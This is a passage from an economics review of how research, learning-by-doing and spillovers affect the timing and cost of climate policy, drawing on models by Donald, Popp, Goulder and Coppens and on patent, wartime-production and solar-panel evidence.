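The high cost of delay depends on two assumptions about knowledge. Existing knowledge in a sector makes new discoveries there more valuable, and each sector builds only on its own knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that better fossil-fuel technology does not directly lead to innovations in renewable energy. They add that their main results would still hold with some borrowing between the sectors, but only if clean research could eventually advance mostly on its own knowledge. The cost of delay also depends on the fixed number of scientists, because every scientist who joins clean research has to leave dirty research. By contrast, David Popp's ENTICE model of climate policy and energy research assumes that energy research only partly crowds out other research.

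Empirical studies report path dependence in research. *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that firms' past work influences their choice between green and dirty innovation. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) reports path dependence across industries, stronger in innovation than in market shares. But it also reports that industries innovate more when the fields they draw on have produced more knowledge, so path dependence does not imply separate stocks of knowledge.

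Clean technologies have borrowed a good deal from other technologies. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of Tesla's first prototype, a petrol car whose engine Tesla's engineers replaced with batteries. The inventors of the modern solar cell at Bell Labs drew on earlier semiconductor research on silicon. The solar cell shows that clean energy can gain from progress that would have happened anyway, although that progress was not in fossil-fuel technology.

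Donald, who presented this work at the annual ASSA meeting of economists in January 2026, modeled clean and dirty technologies that learn from each other. In the simplest version, with one of each, dirty technology keeps its lead permanently unless policy gives clean technology a very large push. This lock-in occurs when

Φ < η(1 − α)(ε − 1)

Φ measures spillovers, which help the technology that is behind. It is the percentage by which clean researchers become more productive when dirty knowledge grows by 1 per cent, plus the percentage by which dirty researchers become more productive when clean knowledge grows by 1 per cent. On the right, η measures how much discoveries increase when more scientists work on a technology, α is now the income share of fuel and similar inputs, and ε is again the elasticity of substitution. Easier substitution helps the technology that is ahead.

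With Donald's values of 0.5 for η, 0.4 for α and 1.86 for the elasticity ε, the right side is 0.26, so fairly modest spillovers prevent lock-in. The right side rises to 0.60 at an elasticity of 3 and to 2.70 at an elasticity of 10. Donald measures spillovers by the share of a technology's patent citations that refer to another technology. Neither share can exceed 1, so Φ cannot exceed 2. This is less than 2.70, so at an elasticity of 10 spillovers could not prevent lock-in.

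Donald's full model covers American transport and electricity generation, with spillovers measured from US patents. In this model, lock-in returns once the elasticity of substitution reaches 2.43, which is below both values that Acemoglu and colleagues used. The two papers therefore differ on substitution as much as on spillovers. Donald took 1.86 from an estimate for electricity generation and used it for transport as well. Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate the elasticity, but expected it to be high once people could store and transport renewable energy efficiently. If they are right, better batteries would bring the economy in Donald's model closer to lock-in.

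### How spillovers change the policy

Donald simulated a carbon price of $51 a tonne together with a 30 per cent tax credit for clean research, at three levels of spillovers. The long-run gain in the table is the improvement in clean technology relative to dirty technology.

| | No spillovers | Measured spillovers | Doubled spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete half the transition, transport | does not apply | 83 years | 18 years |
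| Time to complete half the transition, electricity | does not apply | 97 years | 22 years |
| Long-run gain, transport | none | 2.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Long-run gain, electricity | unlimited | 2.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Cut in emissions in 2035, compared with no policy | 39.4% | 47% | 49.7% |

Without spillovers, the policy is strong enough to move electricity research permanently to clean technology but too weak to do the same for transport, where clean technology starts further behind. With spillovers, a modest policy can work in both sectors. More spillovers make the transition faster, but also smaller because dirty technology also benefits from advances in clean technology.

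The best research subsidies change even more. Donald expresses them as a percentage of the gap between private and social returns common to all technologies. Without spillovers, clean research subsidies should start at 347.5 per cent of this gap in transport and 210.4 per cent in electricity, then fall over a century. With measured spillovers and a carbon price equal to the damage from emissions, they should average only 38.4 per cent in transport and 66 per cent in electricity over the first century. With spillovers, research in many fields contributes to future clean technology, so there is less reason to concentrate on clean research at the start.

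The case for pricing emissions early remains strong. At the lower discount rate, setting the carbon price at a tenth of the damage from emissions costs society the equivalent of 1.49 per cent of consumption, while having no carbon price costs almost 100 per cent. At the higher rate, the losses are 0.29 and 0.87 per cent respectively. Better clean technology alone cuts emissions only slowly, because it also makes the economy larger. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend immediate clean research and, at high elasticities, a small carbon tax. Donald's results, by contrast, weaken the case for early clean research much more than the case for early abatement.

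Donald tested the model on the years after 2010, when hybrid and electric vehicles rose from 2.4 to 9.8 per cent of new light vehicles in the United States, and non-fossil sources rose from 30.1 to 39 per cent of electricity. The model reproduced both increases without being fitted to them, while the version without spillovers predicted a shift towards dirty technology. This is a limited test, since two rising trends over a decade could have other causes, including foreign subsidies. Donald replies that solar prices had been falling steadily for half a century before the German and Chinese subsidies began.

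The estimate is also close to the threshold for lock-in. Donald summarises the balance between spillovers and substitution in one number, and lock-in occurs when that number exceeds 1. It is 0.992 with measured spillovers and 1.01 without them. The 0.992 rises to 0.996 when Donald excludes citations added by patent examiners.

Findings from patent data also differ on how much clean research contributes to other fields. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, cite a finding that later patents refer to clean patents up to 60 per cent more often than to dirty ones, which would justify a larger subsidy for clean research. Donald found that clean technologies contribute little to the whole network of citations. Both findings can be true, because the first is an average per patent and the second depends on how many clean patents there are. How much is lost by waiting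 depends more on what clean research gains from other fields, and Dugoua and Moscona also report that it draws far more on AI and information technology than dirty research does.

Borrowed knowledge does not remove every source of lock-in. In *Transition to Green Technology along the Supply Chain*, Aghion, Barrage and colleagues (2025) studied hydrogen in trucking, aviation and other heavy transport. They found that the economy could remain stuck with high emissions even under a carbon price equal to the damage emissions cause. In the May 2026 version, they conclude that governments generally also need to subsidize particular sectors, and that a government able to afford only small subsidies should target the sectors nearest the final customer.

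### Crossover and the difficulty of new ideas

Donald also considered research that becomes harder as knowledge grows. Let ζ be the percentage by which researchers' productivity falls when all technologies advance by 1 per cent. The condition for lock-in becomes

Φ + ζ < η(1 − α)(ε − 1)

Both quantities on the left help the lagging field catch up. Crossover lets it use what the leader has learned. If ideas get harder to find, the leader has already used up its easy ones, while the lagging field still has many left. With Donald's values, a ζ above 0.26 would prevent lock-in even if no knowledge crossed over. If past discoveries made new ones easier, ζ would be negative and the leader would be harder to catch.

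Learning-by-doing has the opposite effect to crossover. In Donald's model it acts like a higher elasticity, because the technology with more customers also gains more experience. It helps clean technology extend a lead it already has, but cannot create that lead.

When two fields compete, how far a late start sets one back depends on how much knowledge crosses over from the other and on whether ideas get harder or easier to find. If half of every advance in dirty technology also improved clean technology, a ten-year delay in the earlier example would add five years of catching up instead of ten. Safety research could gain in the same way if models and methods from capability research are useful to it, and if its own easier problems are still unsolved when more researchers arrive. But in Donald's model, spillovers work by making existing researchers more productive, so a field with no researchers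 gains nothing from them.

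## Simulation models: the size of the effect on cost and timing

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, every scientist who joins clean research leaves dirty research. A real energy programme may also hire people who would otherwise have worked on medicines or software, and losing that work is part of the programme's cost. Simulation models cover enough of the economy for researchers to compare this loss with the savings from cheaper abatement. Published estimates of the savings from technological progress range from almost nothing to more than two thirds of the cost of climate policy, and a few assumptions about research and energy explain most of the disagreement.

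### Adding research to DICE

William Nordhaus's DICE is one of the best-known integrated assessment models. It treats the world as a single economy and searches for the path of investment and emissions cuts that gives people the most well-being over several centuries, after discounting. Technology in DICE improves at a rate that policy cannot affect. *ENTICE* (Popp 2003) adds energy research to the model, so that policy can affect that rate.

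In Popp's version the economy needs energy, which it can get by burning fossil fuel or by knowing how to manage with less of it:

E = (αH^ρ + F^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here E is effective energy, H is the stock of energy knowledge, and α sets how much fuel that knowledge saves. F is fossil fuel, adjusted for efficiency gains that would happen anyway. Popp set ρ at 0.41, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 1.7. Knowledge can therefore replace fuel, but each further unit of knowledge replaces less fuel.

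In each ten-year period, research spending R adds an amount h to the stock of knowledge:

h = aR^bH^φ

Doubling research spending produces only 13 per cent more new knowledge when b is 0.18, and doubling the existing stock of knowledge makes the same spending 44 per cent more productive when φ is 0.53. Old ideas therefore help produce new ones, but less than proportionally, and the percentage growth of knowledge slows as the stock grows. Popp chose these values so that research would respond to energy prices about as strongly as energy patents had in the past, with an elasticity of 0.35.

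Because of spillovers, firms in the model do too little research. They stop when one more dollar of energy research would return four times as much as a dollar of ordinary investment. Popp assumed that other research is equally valuable and that each new dollar of energy research crowds out 50 cents of it. An extra dollar of energy research then costs the economy $3: the dollar itself, plus $2 for the other research lost. With no crowding out the cost would be $1, and with complete crowding out it would be $5.

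There is only weak evidence that each extra dollar of energy research displaces half a dollar of other research. Popp compared energy research with other research in American industry from 1972 to 1998 and found that each extra dollar of energy research was associated with 41 cents less of other research. But the standard error was $1.09, so the data fit no crowding out and complete crowding out almost equally well.

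### A small gain that arrives late

To isolate the effect of induced innovation, Popp calculated the benefit of the best carbon tax twice, once letting energy research respond to the tax and once holding research at the level it would have had without any climate policy. The tax was worth $1.74 trillion with research fixed and $1.88 trillion when research could respond, a gain of 8.3 per cent. Both figures are the present value of extra consumption, in 1990 dollars.

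Almost nothing else changed. The best tax for 2005 was $10.16 per ton of carbon instead of $10.17, and warming after a century was 0.04 per cent lower, or about a thousandth of a degree. When Popp required emissions to be the same in both runs, the gain was still 8.1 per cent, so nearly all of it came from cheaper abatement rather than a cooler climate.

The effect in any one year is small because the tax is small. In 2005 it made up 3.5 per cent of the price of fossil fuel and raised energy research from $13.14 billion to $13.34 billion. The gain comes from such differences adding up over about 300 years, during which knowledge accumulates and does not decay.

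At first, induced innovation makes people worse off. The extra research immediately displaces research in other fields and lowers investment, while the resulting knowledge saves a little fuel in each of many later years. The cumulative benefit of the tax is therefore lower with induced research than without it until about 2125. An additional $1 billion of energy research in 1995 also causes a loss at first, but its eventual net benefit is $5.12 billion.

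Popp also tried a much stricter policy that kept emissions at their 1995 level. The policy cost more than the damage it prevented in this model, but induced innovation reduced the net loss by 5.6 per cent, from $7.84 trillion to $7.40 trillion. This was a smaller percentage saving than under the best tax, but about three times as many dollars. Popp attributes the smaller percentage to crowding out, because a strict policy draws more resources into energy research. Without crowding out, the saving was a little over 8 per cent.

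The table shows how the gain for the best tax depends on other assumptions.

| Assumption | Gain from induced innovation |
|---|---|
| Main version, half of new research displaces other research | 8.3% |
| No crowding out, research adjusts | 43.6% |
| No crowding out, research stays as in the main version | 9.5% |
| Complete crowding out, research adjusts | 1.8% |
| Complete crowding out, research stays as in the main version | 7.6% |
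| Subsidies make up for what firms neglect | 14.0% |
| Knowledge decays by 10% a decade, and research rises to replace it | 7.1% |
| Knowledge decays by 10% a decade, and research stays near historical levels | 4.4% |

Crowding out matters much more when research can adjust, because it then affects how much research firms do as well as what each dollar of research costs society. The gain also depends on how productive research is. When Popp halved the energy saved by each dollar of research, the gain fell by about half. Making research respond twice as strongly to prices raised the gain only to 8.8 per cent.

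Removing crowding out barely raised the value of the best tax, from $1.88 trillion in the main version to $1.89 trillion. The figure of 43.6 per cent is large because the same tax with research held fixed was worth only $1.32 trillion, down from $1.74 trillion in the main version. Induced research therefore accounted for much more of the policy's benefit.

Crowding out may work differently in AI. Popp counts displaced research as a loss because it would have made the economy more productive. Moving people from vaccine research to AI safety would cause the same kind of loss, but moving them from research that makes AI systems more capable would also slow the work that creates the danger, which could be a benefit.

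### Why the models disagree

In ENTICE, knowledge saves fuel, but the economy has no clean fuel to switch to. *ENTICE-BR* (Popp, 2004) adds a backstop technology, a carbon-free source of energy that never becomes scarce. In its main version, each doubling of knowledge about the backstop lowers its price by 24 per cent.

Having a backstop added more to the value of the best carbon tax than using research to lower the backstop's price. With the middle of three starting prices, the tax was worth $1.88 trillion without a backstop, $2.15 trillion with a backstop at a fixed price, and $2.31 trillion when research could lower that price. The research that the tax itself induced accounted for a gain of 6.8 per cent, slightly less than in the first model.

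The backstop and research on it raised the value of consumption by $9.36 trillion even without a climate policy. The tax added only $2.31 trillion. Someone who compared a world with the tax and the backstop to a world with neither would find a benefit of $11.67 trillion and might credit all of it to the tax.

ENTICE-BR also shows a weak form of Goulder and Mathai's result on timing. Early emissions cuts were slightly smaller when research could respond to the tax. The extra research made fossil fuels obsolete sooner, so there was less reason to cut their use early.

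Other modelers reached very different figures. Nordhaus added research to DICE to create R&DICE, but kept the economy's total research fixed, so new energy research displaced an equal amount of other research. Lawrence Goulder and Stephen Schneider modeled the United States, assuming that research is costly and that fossil and non-fossil energy are complements, which limits how far one can replace the other. Reyer Gerlagh and Bob van der Zwaan instead used learning-by-doing in a world model with a carbon-free alternative, and Alan Manne and Richard Richels used it for electricity.

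| Model | Source of progress | Reported effect | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&DICE | Research | Small | Total research is fixed, so crowding out is complete |
| Goulder and Schneider | Research | The same emissions cut costs 10–15% less | Research draws resources from other sectors, and clean energy is a poor replacement for fossil energy |
| ENTICE | Research | Policy is worth 8.3% more | Half of new research displaces other research, and there is no clean fuel |
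| ENTICE-BR | Research | Policy is worth 6.8% more | Half of new research displaces other research, and a clean fuel exists even without the research |
| Gerlagh and van der Zwaan | Learning | Welfare improves threefold | A clean fuel gets cheaper with use, with no crowding out of research |
| Manne and Richels | Learning | Meeting a limit of 550 parts per million costs 42–72% less | Learning lowers emissions even without a policy |

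These figures measure different things, so their order in the table is only a rough guide. In the last row, Manne and Richels compared a world in which electricity technologies improve with use to one in which they do not, which is not an estimate of induced innovation. As Goulder explains, emissions in the first world are much lower even without a policy, especially after about 2060, so less abatement is needed to meet the limit. Finding the induced part would take another run with learning held at its no-policy level, which is how Popp treated research. The saving also depended heavily on how cheap the new electricity could become. Manne and Richels started from 9.6 cents a kilowatt-hour and got the 42 per cent saving with a minimum of 5.5 cents and the 72 per cent saving with a minimum of 3.5 cents.

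Popp argues that learning models exaggerate the savings because they leave out crowding out, the other research that society gives up. Removing crowding out from ENTICE-BR raised the gain from induced innovation from 6.0 per cent to between 12.2 and 30.5 per cent, while assuming complete crowding out left almost no gain. But even 30.5 per cent is far below a threefold improvement, so crowding out probably explains only part of the gap. Some learning also happens on factory floors and building sites, where it does not take scientists away from other work.

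The simulations show more consistently that research subsidies are a poor substitute for a carbon tax. In ENTICE-BR, even the best subsidies achieved almost nothing without a tax, because firms had no reason to burn less fossil fuel. Goulder and Schneider studied a 15 per cent cut in American emissions over a century. Goulder reports that research subsidies alone cost about ten times as much as subsidies combined with a carbon tax, while a carbon tax alone cost about the same as the combination. Research can come well before abatement, but it helps only if firms later have a reason to use the results.

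### Announcing a tax in advance

A government can encourage early research without requiring early abatement by announcing a carbon tax some years before it takes effect. Goulder tested this in the Goulder–Schneider model with a tax of $25 per ton that began in 2010. In one run the tax came as a surprise, and in the other the government announced it in 2000.

After the announcement, producers of alternative energy immediately began expanding their research. Installing twice as much new equipment in a single year costs more than twice as much, and the same is true of hiring researchers, so firms save money by spreading the expansion over more years. Fossil-fuel companies also had ten years to reduce their research and equipment gradually.

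The surprise tax cost $272.8 billion in lost output between 2000 and 2100, discounted at 5 per cent a year. When Goulder lowered the announced tax so that it cut total emissions by the same amount, it cost $181.2 billion, or 34 per cent less. At the full $25, the announced tax cost $280.9 billion, slightly more than the surprise tax, and cut emissions further. Announcing the tax in advance therefore made each tonne of abatement cheaper, but the total cost would fall only if the government also reduced the tax.

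Firms in the model believe the announcement completely. Real firms may expect a later government to cancel the tax, and would then do less to prepare for it. Goulder concludes that a law is likely to save more than a non-binding pledge. The size of the saving is also uncertain, because it depends on how much costs rise when firms expand quickly, and there is little good evidence about that.

### The models that governments use

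A study of a single model cannot show how common that model's assumptions are. Coppens and colleagues started with a list of 87 integrated assessment models. They kept those that were global, in recent use, designed to estimate the cost of cutting energy emissions, and used in more than one project, which left 22 model families.

Progress is exogenous in 13 of these families. In another five, which Coppens and colleagues call semi-endogenous, clean technology gets cheaper as people use it, but the carbon price does not reflect the value of that experience. Only the remaining four count later savings as a reason to start early, and only two of the 22 families include spending on research. Most of the models therefore leave out the mechanism that the argument for early abatement depends on.

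Coppens and colleagues worked out what such omissions do to the best policy. They represent learning by multiplying the marginal abatement cost, φμ/σ, by

(cumulative abatement now ÷ cumulative abatement at the start)^(−χ)

so that 1 per cent more experience lowers the cost by χ per cent. As in Goulder and Mathai's learning model, it is then worth paying for experience as well as for avoided damage, and early emissions may be higher or lower than without progress. The government rewards the two separately, with a subsidy for abatement equal to the later savings and a carbon tax equal to the damage from one more tonne. In the long run, emissions are lower.

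If progress comes from research, the best policy subsidizes research but not abatement. Coppens and colleagues proved that the best carbon tax, emissions and warming are then the same as if costs had fallen along the same path on their own, provided that research spending is small relative to the whole economy. This result holds only under the best policy. If a government fails to fund the research, the cost reductions do not happen, and waiting for them is a mistake.

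Coppens and colleagues also compared how knowledge grows in learning models and in models where clean and dirty research compete. In learning models, each improvement takes more experience than the one before, which matches the cost records of many real technologies. In most models of competing research, existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to find, and Coppens and colleagues point out that such models cannot reproduce those records. This is one reason to be cautious about Acemoglu and colleagues' low carbon taxes, which depend on a temporary research subsidy making clean technology cheap.

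### How much progress changes the best policy

Coppens and colleagues measured technological progress in the models using 739 scenarios from 13 model families, drawn from two public databases. In these scenarios, a given cut in emissions costs more the earlier it happens. Without technological progress it would cost the same at any time, so the difference shows how fast the modellers expect costs to fall.

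In the same scenarios, abatement costs halve about every 25 years at first if they fall with time, or drop by 14 per cent with each doubling of cumulative abatement if they fall with experience. Coppens and colleagues could not determine how much each lowers costs, because time and cumulative abatement rise together in the scenarios. The estimates also reflect what modellers expect, which may prove wrong.

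They then put each form of progress into a small model that weighs abatement costs against climate damage. The table shows the best policy in each case. Costs are per tonne of carbon dioxide, and emissions are in billions of tonnes a year.

| | No progress | Exogenous progress | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal abatement cost, 2020 | $191 | $140 | $213 |
| Marginal abatement cost, 2050 | $421 | $285 | $346 |
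| Emissions, 2030 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 30.5 |
| Emissions, 2050 | 38.6 | 32.3 | 25.7 |
| Emissions, 2100 | 35.3 | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.0°C | 2.5°C | 2.4°C |

Exogenous progress and learning both lower warming in 2100 by at least 0.5°C, but they have opposite effects on emissions in the next few years. With exogenous progress it is best to wait, and emissions stay above the no-progress path until 2036, whereas with learning they fall rapidly in the first ten years. The marginal cost worth paying in 2020 is $213 a tonne with learning, $73 more than with exogenous progress. Climate damage accounts for $143 of the $213. The other $70 is the value of the experience gained for future learning, and it explains nearly all of the $73 difference.

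Much of the half-degree benefit comes from having better technology rather than from starting early. To separate the two effects, Coppens and colleagues built a second version of the learning case, in which abatement costs at each date were the same as in the original but did not depend on earlier abatement. Compared with this version, taking account of experience raised the initial marginal cost by 41 per cent, lowered emissions in 2050 by 10 per cent, and reduced warming in 2100 by 0.13°C. Only about a fifth of the reduction in warming in the learning case therefore depends on cutting emissions early to gain experience. Coppens and colleagues regard even these figures as upper limits, since some progress would happen anyway.

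The results change if governments must keep warming below 1.75°C. Compared with no progress, exogenous progress then lowers the initial marginal cost by 26 per cent and learning lowers it by 33 per cent. Both raise early emissions, although learning raises them less. Learning had the same effect under Schwoon and Tol's strictest limit.

The effect of learning also depends on the discount rate. When Coppens and colleagues gave future well-being the same weight as present well-being, learning lowered the initial marginal cost from $384 to $344 instead of raising it. When they discounted future well-being by 2 per cent a year, learning reduced warming in 2100 by only 0.4°C. They didn't model uncertainty about how fast technology will improve, but they expect it to favor somewhat earlier abatement. Because abatement costs rise ever more steeply, progress that falls short of expectations would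 raise costs more than progress that exceeds them by the same amount would lower costs.

A reduction of 0.13°C is still more than a hundred times the effect in ENTICE. Most of the difference probably comes from how ambitious the policies are. Popp's tax of $10.16 per ton of carbon is equivalent to less than $3 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and it cuts emissions by about 5 per cent in 2025. In the model of Coppens and colleagues, the best policy with learning roughly halves emissions by 2030. Making abatement cheaper cannot affect the climate much if a government plans hardly any of it. Learning is also free in their model, while research in Popp's costs three times what firms spend on it.

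### Grubb's criticism of DICE

Michael Grubb, one of the economists who replied to Wigley in 1996, argues that DICE understates the value of early action because it omits inertia and induced innovation. The planner in DICE can cut emissions at any speed, and clean technology gets cheaper without anyone investing in it. In the model, optimal spending on abatement therefore starts low and rises about tenfold, reaching almost 5 per cent of world output early in the next century.

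*Dynamic determinants of optimal global climate policy* (Grubb, Salas and colleagues, 2023) examines a simpler model that includes both. Its main new quantity is pliability, Grubb's term for a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far early spending permanently changes the energy system. At 0, low emissions remain expensive to maintain, while at 1, all abatement costs are transition costs, and a clean economy is no more expensive to run once the transition is complete. A new electricity grid is one such transition cost, since a country builds it once and then uses it for decades.

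Pliability can change the best path of spending from rising to falling. At a value of 1, the best spending starts at more than 1 per cent of world output, stays there for two or three decades, and then falls. At 0.5, it peaks at about half the level of the standard case, and in about half the time. When Grubb's group added the same features to DICE itself, high pliability made the best initial spending four times as large. Grubb and Wieners found that, with a changeover lasting 20 to 40 years, the best policy kept warming about a degree lower than in standard DICE.

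Popp added induced innovation to DICE to create ENTICE, and found almost no change in the tax or in emissions. This result does not refute the criticism, because ENTICE leaves out the two features that Grubb considers most important for timing. It includes research but not learning-by-doing, and its planner can change the energy system quickly at no extra cost.

Coppens and colleagues come closer, since they include both learning and a penalty that grows with the square of the speed of abatement. Their results support Grubb's claims that most models used for policy leave out the reward for early experience and that including it considerably raises the price worth paying for early cuts. However, they find an effect on warming of 0.13°C rather than a whole degree.

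Some of this gap comes from differences between the two comparisons. Coppens and colleagues kept inertia and the path of costs unchanged and removed only the value of experience. Grubb's standard case has neither inertia nor pliability, so the fourfold increase in spending combines the effects of both. Schwoon and Tol showed that inertia is a reason to start early even without learning, and in their model learning had little further effect on timing once inertia was included.

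The models also differ in how much of the cost of abatement can disappear. Coppens and colleagues let costs fall by 14 per cent with each doubling of experience, so the savings come more and more slowly, whereas in a fully pliable system the lasting cost disappears. Grubb defends high values of pliability on the grounds that renewable electricity is now often cheaper than fossil electricity and that electric cars are following. The historical rates that Coppens and colleagues cite are 32 per cent for solar power and 42 per cent for batteries, but zero for nuclear power and hydroelectricity. A single pliability for the whole economy does not capture this difference, and the case for paying high early costs is much stronger for technologies like solar panels than for those like nuclear reactors.

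## Statistical evidence from energy: prices, patents and falling costs

The learning rates that Coppens and colleagues cite, from 42 per cent for batteries to zero for nuclear power, come from historical records of cost and output. These records can show that a technology became cheaper as people used more of it, but the case for early action also depends on whether it would have become cheaper anyway. Economists have tried to answer this question by comparing energy prices and regulations with the patents that followed, by studying periods when output rose for reasons unrelated to cost, and by breaking down a product's cost to identify which changes reduced it.

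### Inventors and energy prices

When energy prices jumped in 1973, American inventors reacted almost at once. Solar energy patents, counted by year of application, rose from 10 in 1972 to 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. David Popp measured this response in 2002, using US patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies, and summarised the results in *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003). He used each technology's share of all successful domestic applications, so that a general rise in patenting would not look like a rise in energy research.

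The long-run elasticity, on which Popp later based ENTICE, was 0.354, which means that a lasting 10 per cent rise in energy prices raised energy patenting by about 3.5 per cent. Popp assumed that inventors form their expectations from past prices and give each year 0.829 times the weight of the year after it. With these weights, half of the full response arrives within 3.7 years, and the mean lag is 4.9 years. (Popp's summary prints the two figures the other way round.)

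Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp explains this by diminishing returns to research within a field. Citations support the explanation, since later inventors were less and less likely to cite each new energy patent. The estimated effect of prices also depends on accounting for diminishing returns. When Popp replaced the citation-weighted stock of knowledge with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce research.

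Popp found that in 13 energy-intensive industries, new inventions accounted for about a third of the change in energy use after prices changed. The rest came from substitution, such as using more labour or equipment in place of energy. The median patent saved $14.5 million worth of energy in the long run, and the industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research for each patent. Popp warns against expecting the same return elsewhere, because these industries had unusually large potential savings.

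Most of the more recent studies have found that prices affect the direction of research. In a December 2025 handbook chapter, Dugoua and Moscona describe a study of car makers in which higher fuel prices led to more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. The effect was too weak to change the industry quickly. In the study's simulations, clean knowledge overtook dirty knowledge by the 2020s only if fuel cost 20 per cent more. The European carbon market also raised low-carbon patenting among the firms it regulated, with no sign that this crowded out their other research.

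Two other findings in the chapter suggest limits to what a price rise can do. When natural gas prices jumped, most of the additional clean inventions came from people who already worked on clean technology, so the number of trained inventors may limit the response for years. One study also found that rising demand for wind power produced only incremental improvements, which a patent count weights the same as breakthroughs.

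### Scrubbers and the form of a rule

Popp's work on scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from coal power stations' exhaust, shows that regulation can affect what people invent as well as how much. Before 1990, American law required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. Because plants gained nothing by removing more, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run, and their work had no effect on the share of sulphur dioxide removed.

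The 1990 Clean Air Act required larger cuts and introduced tradable permits. Power companies could choose how to cut emissions, and those that cut more than required could sell their spare permits. Many switched to low-sulphur coal or bought permits, so fewer needed better scrubbers, and scrubber patents became less common. But the new inventions were better for the environment. Each year's new knowledge raised the removal rate by 1.71 per cent, and in 1995, the first year of trading, power companies installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95 per cent of sulphur dioxide.

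The old rule induced innovation, and it led to more patents than the new one. Over the whole period, an average scrubber patent took $1.5 million of research and saved the industry about $6 million. But the old rule did not reward exceeding the standard. Early regulation can therefore make compliance cheaper without making a stricter standard easier to meet later, although the case for early abatement usually rests on those later, deeper cuts.

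### Experience curves and Nordhaus's objection

Patents measure the response of research. For learning-by-doing, most of the evidence comes from experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to the total amount ever made:

cost = c₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Q is cumulative output, c₀ is the cost when cumulative output is Q₀, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, or the percentage saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent. At that rate, a panel that costs $100 when manufacturers have made a million will cost $80 after two million and $64 after four million.

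William Nordhaus explained in 2014 why b may not measure learning at all. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out the argument in a model where cost also falls at a rate a whatever anyone produces:

cost = c₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b) × e^(−at)

If cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, then Q/Q₀ equals e^(gt), and the equation becomes

cost = c₀ × e^(−(bg + a)t)

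The data now reveal only the sum bg + a. Strong learning with no exogenous progress fits them exactly as well as exogenous progress with no learning. Someone who leaves out exogenous progress and fits an ordinary experience curve will credit the whole fall to output and find

measured b = b + a/g

The measured b is too high whenever a, the rate at which costs fall for reasons other than experience, is above zero. Suppose that experience has no effect, costs fall by 5 per cent a year for other reasons, and cumulative output grows by 15 per cent a year. The measured b is then one third, which gives a learning rate of 21 per cent. That is about the usual estimate for a young technology, yet subsidising production would do nothing to lower costs.

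Customers add to the problem, because they buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. In Nordhaus's model

g = (d + εa)/(1 − εb)

where d is the growth in demand at a constant price and ε is now the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Exogenous progress raises sales as well as lowering costs, so a correlation between output and cost would appear even if output had no effect on cost.

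Adding a time trend to the calculation rarely solves this, because cumulative output usually rises so smoothly that it is hard to distinguish from the passage of time. The estimates then swing widely with small changes in method. Coppens and colleagues had the same problem in their scenarios. The effect of research is similarly hard to separate from the effect of installing more panels. Dugoua and Moscona plotted the cost of solar panels against installed capacity and then against the accumulated stock of solar patents, on logarithmic scales. Both plots are nearly straight lines, with correlations of about −0.98. The same data could therefore support subsidizing either installation or research.

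### Wartime factories

To measure learning separately, economists need output to change for reasons unrelated to cost, and preferably to fall as well as rise. American military production in the Second World War met both conditions, because the armed forces ordered what they needed at almost any price and cut their orders when the need passed. Ford's production of one armoured car, for example, reached 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, while the labour needed for each car kept falling.

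Lafond and colleagues collected three sets of wartime data: monthly labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, unit costs for more than 500 military products, and price indices for army contracts. They estimated the effect of experience with and without a time trend. The table converts their coefficients into learning rates, and its last column gives the share of the average cost reduction that the time trend explains.

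| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share explained by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

As Nordhaus's formula implies, the learning rate is lower in every row once the calculation allows for other progress. Experience still has a clear effect in two of the three data sets, but the estimate for contract prices is too imprecise to rule out zero. In the version published in 2022, Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and exogenous progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions".

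The time trend may not be entirely independent of demand. It implies that labour hours fell by about 23 per cent a year regardless of experience, far faster than ordinary economic progress. Factories were installing new machinery throughout the war, and an earlier study of Liberty ships, the mass-produced American cargo ships, had credited most of the gains in labour productivity in building them to added equipment. If war orders paid for the machinery, demand also caused part of the trend.

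The effect of experience includes anything that grew with the production of a particular item, such as research on how to make it, as well as workers getting better at their jobs. This matters a great deal to a government that could pay for the research directly, but little to one deciding whether to create demand, which needs to know whether more orders will lower the cost.

### What made solar panels cheaper

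Solar panels are the best-documented case of falling costs in energy. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) avoided the problem with experience curves by instead writing an equation for the cost of a solar module (the finished panel, without its installation) based on quantities such as its efficiency, the price of silicon and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much each quantity contributed to the fall in cost from $29.07 a watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

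They then assigned each contribution to a cause. Research covers changes that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line. Learning covers small improvements from repeating routine production. Scale covers savings from larger factories and bulk purchases.

| Change | Share of the cost reduction, 1980–2012 | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 23% | Research |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 21% | Half research, half scale |
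| Cheaper silicon | 16% | Almost all from the semiconductor industry |
| Less silicon used | 14% | Research |
| Larger wafers | 11% | Research |
| Larger factories | 11% | Scale |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | Learning |
| Other factory costs | −4% | Not assigned |

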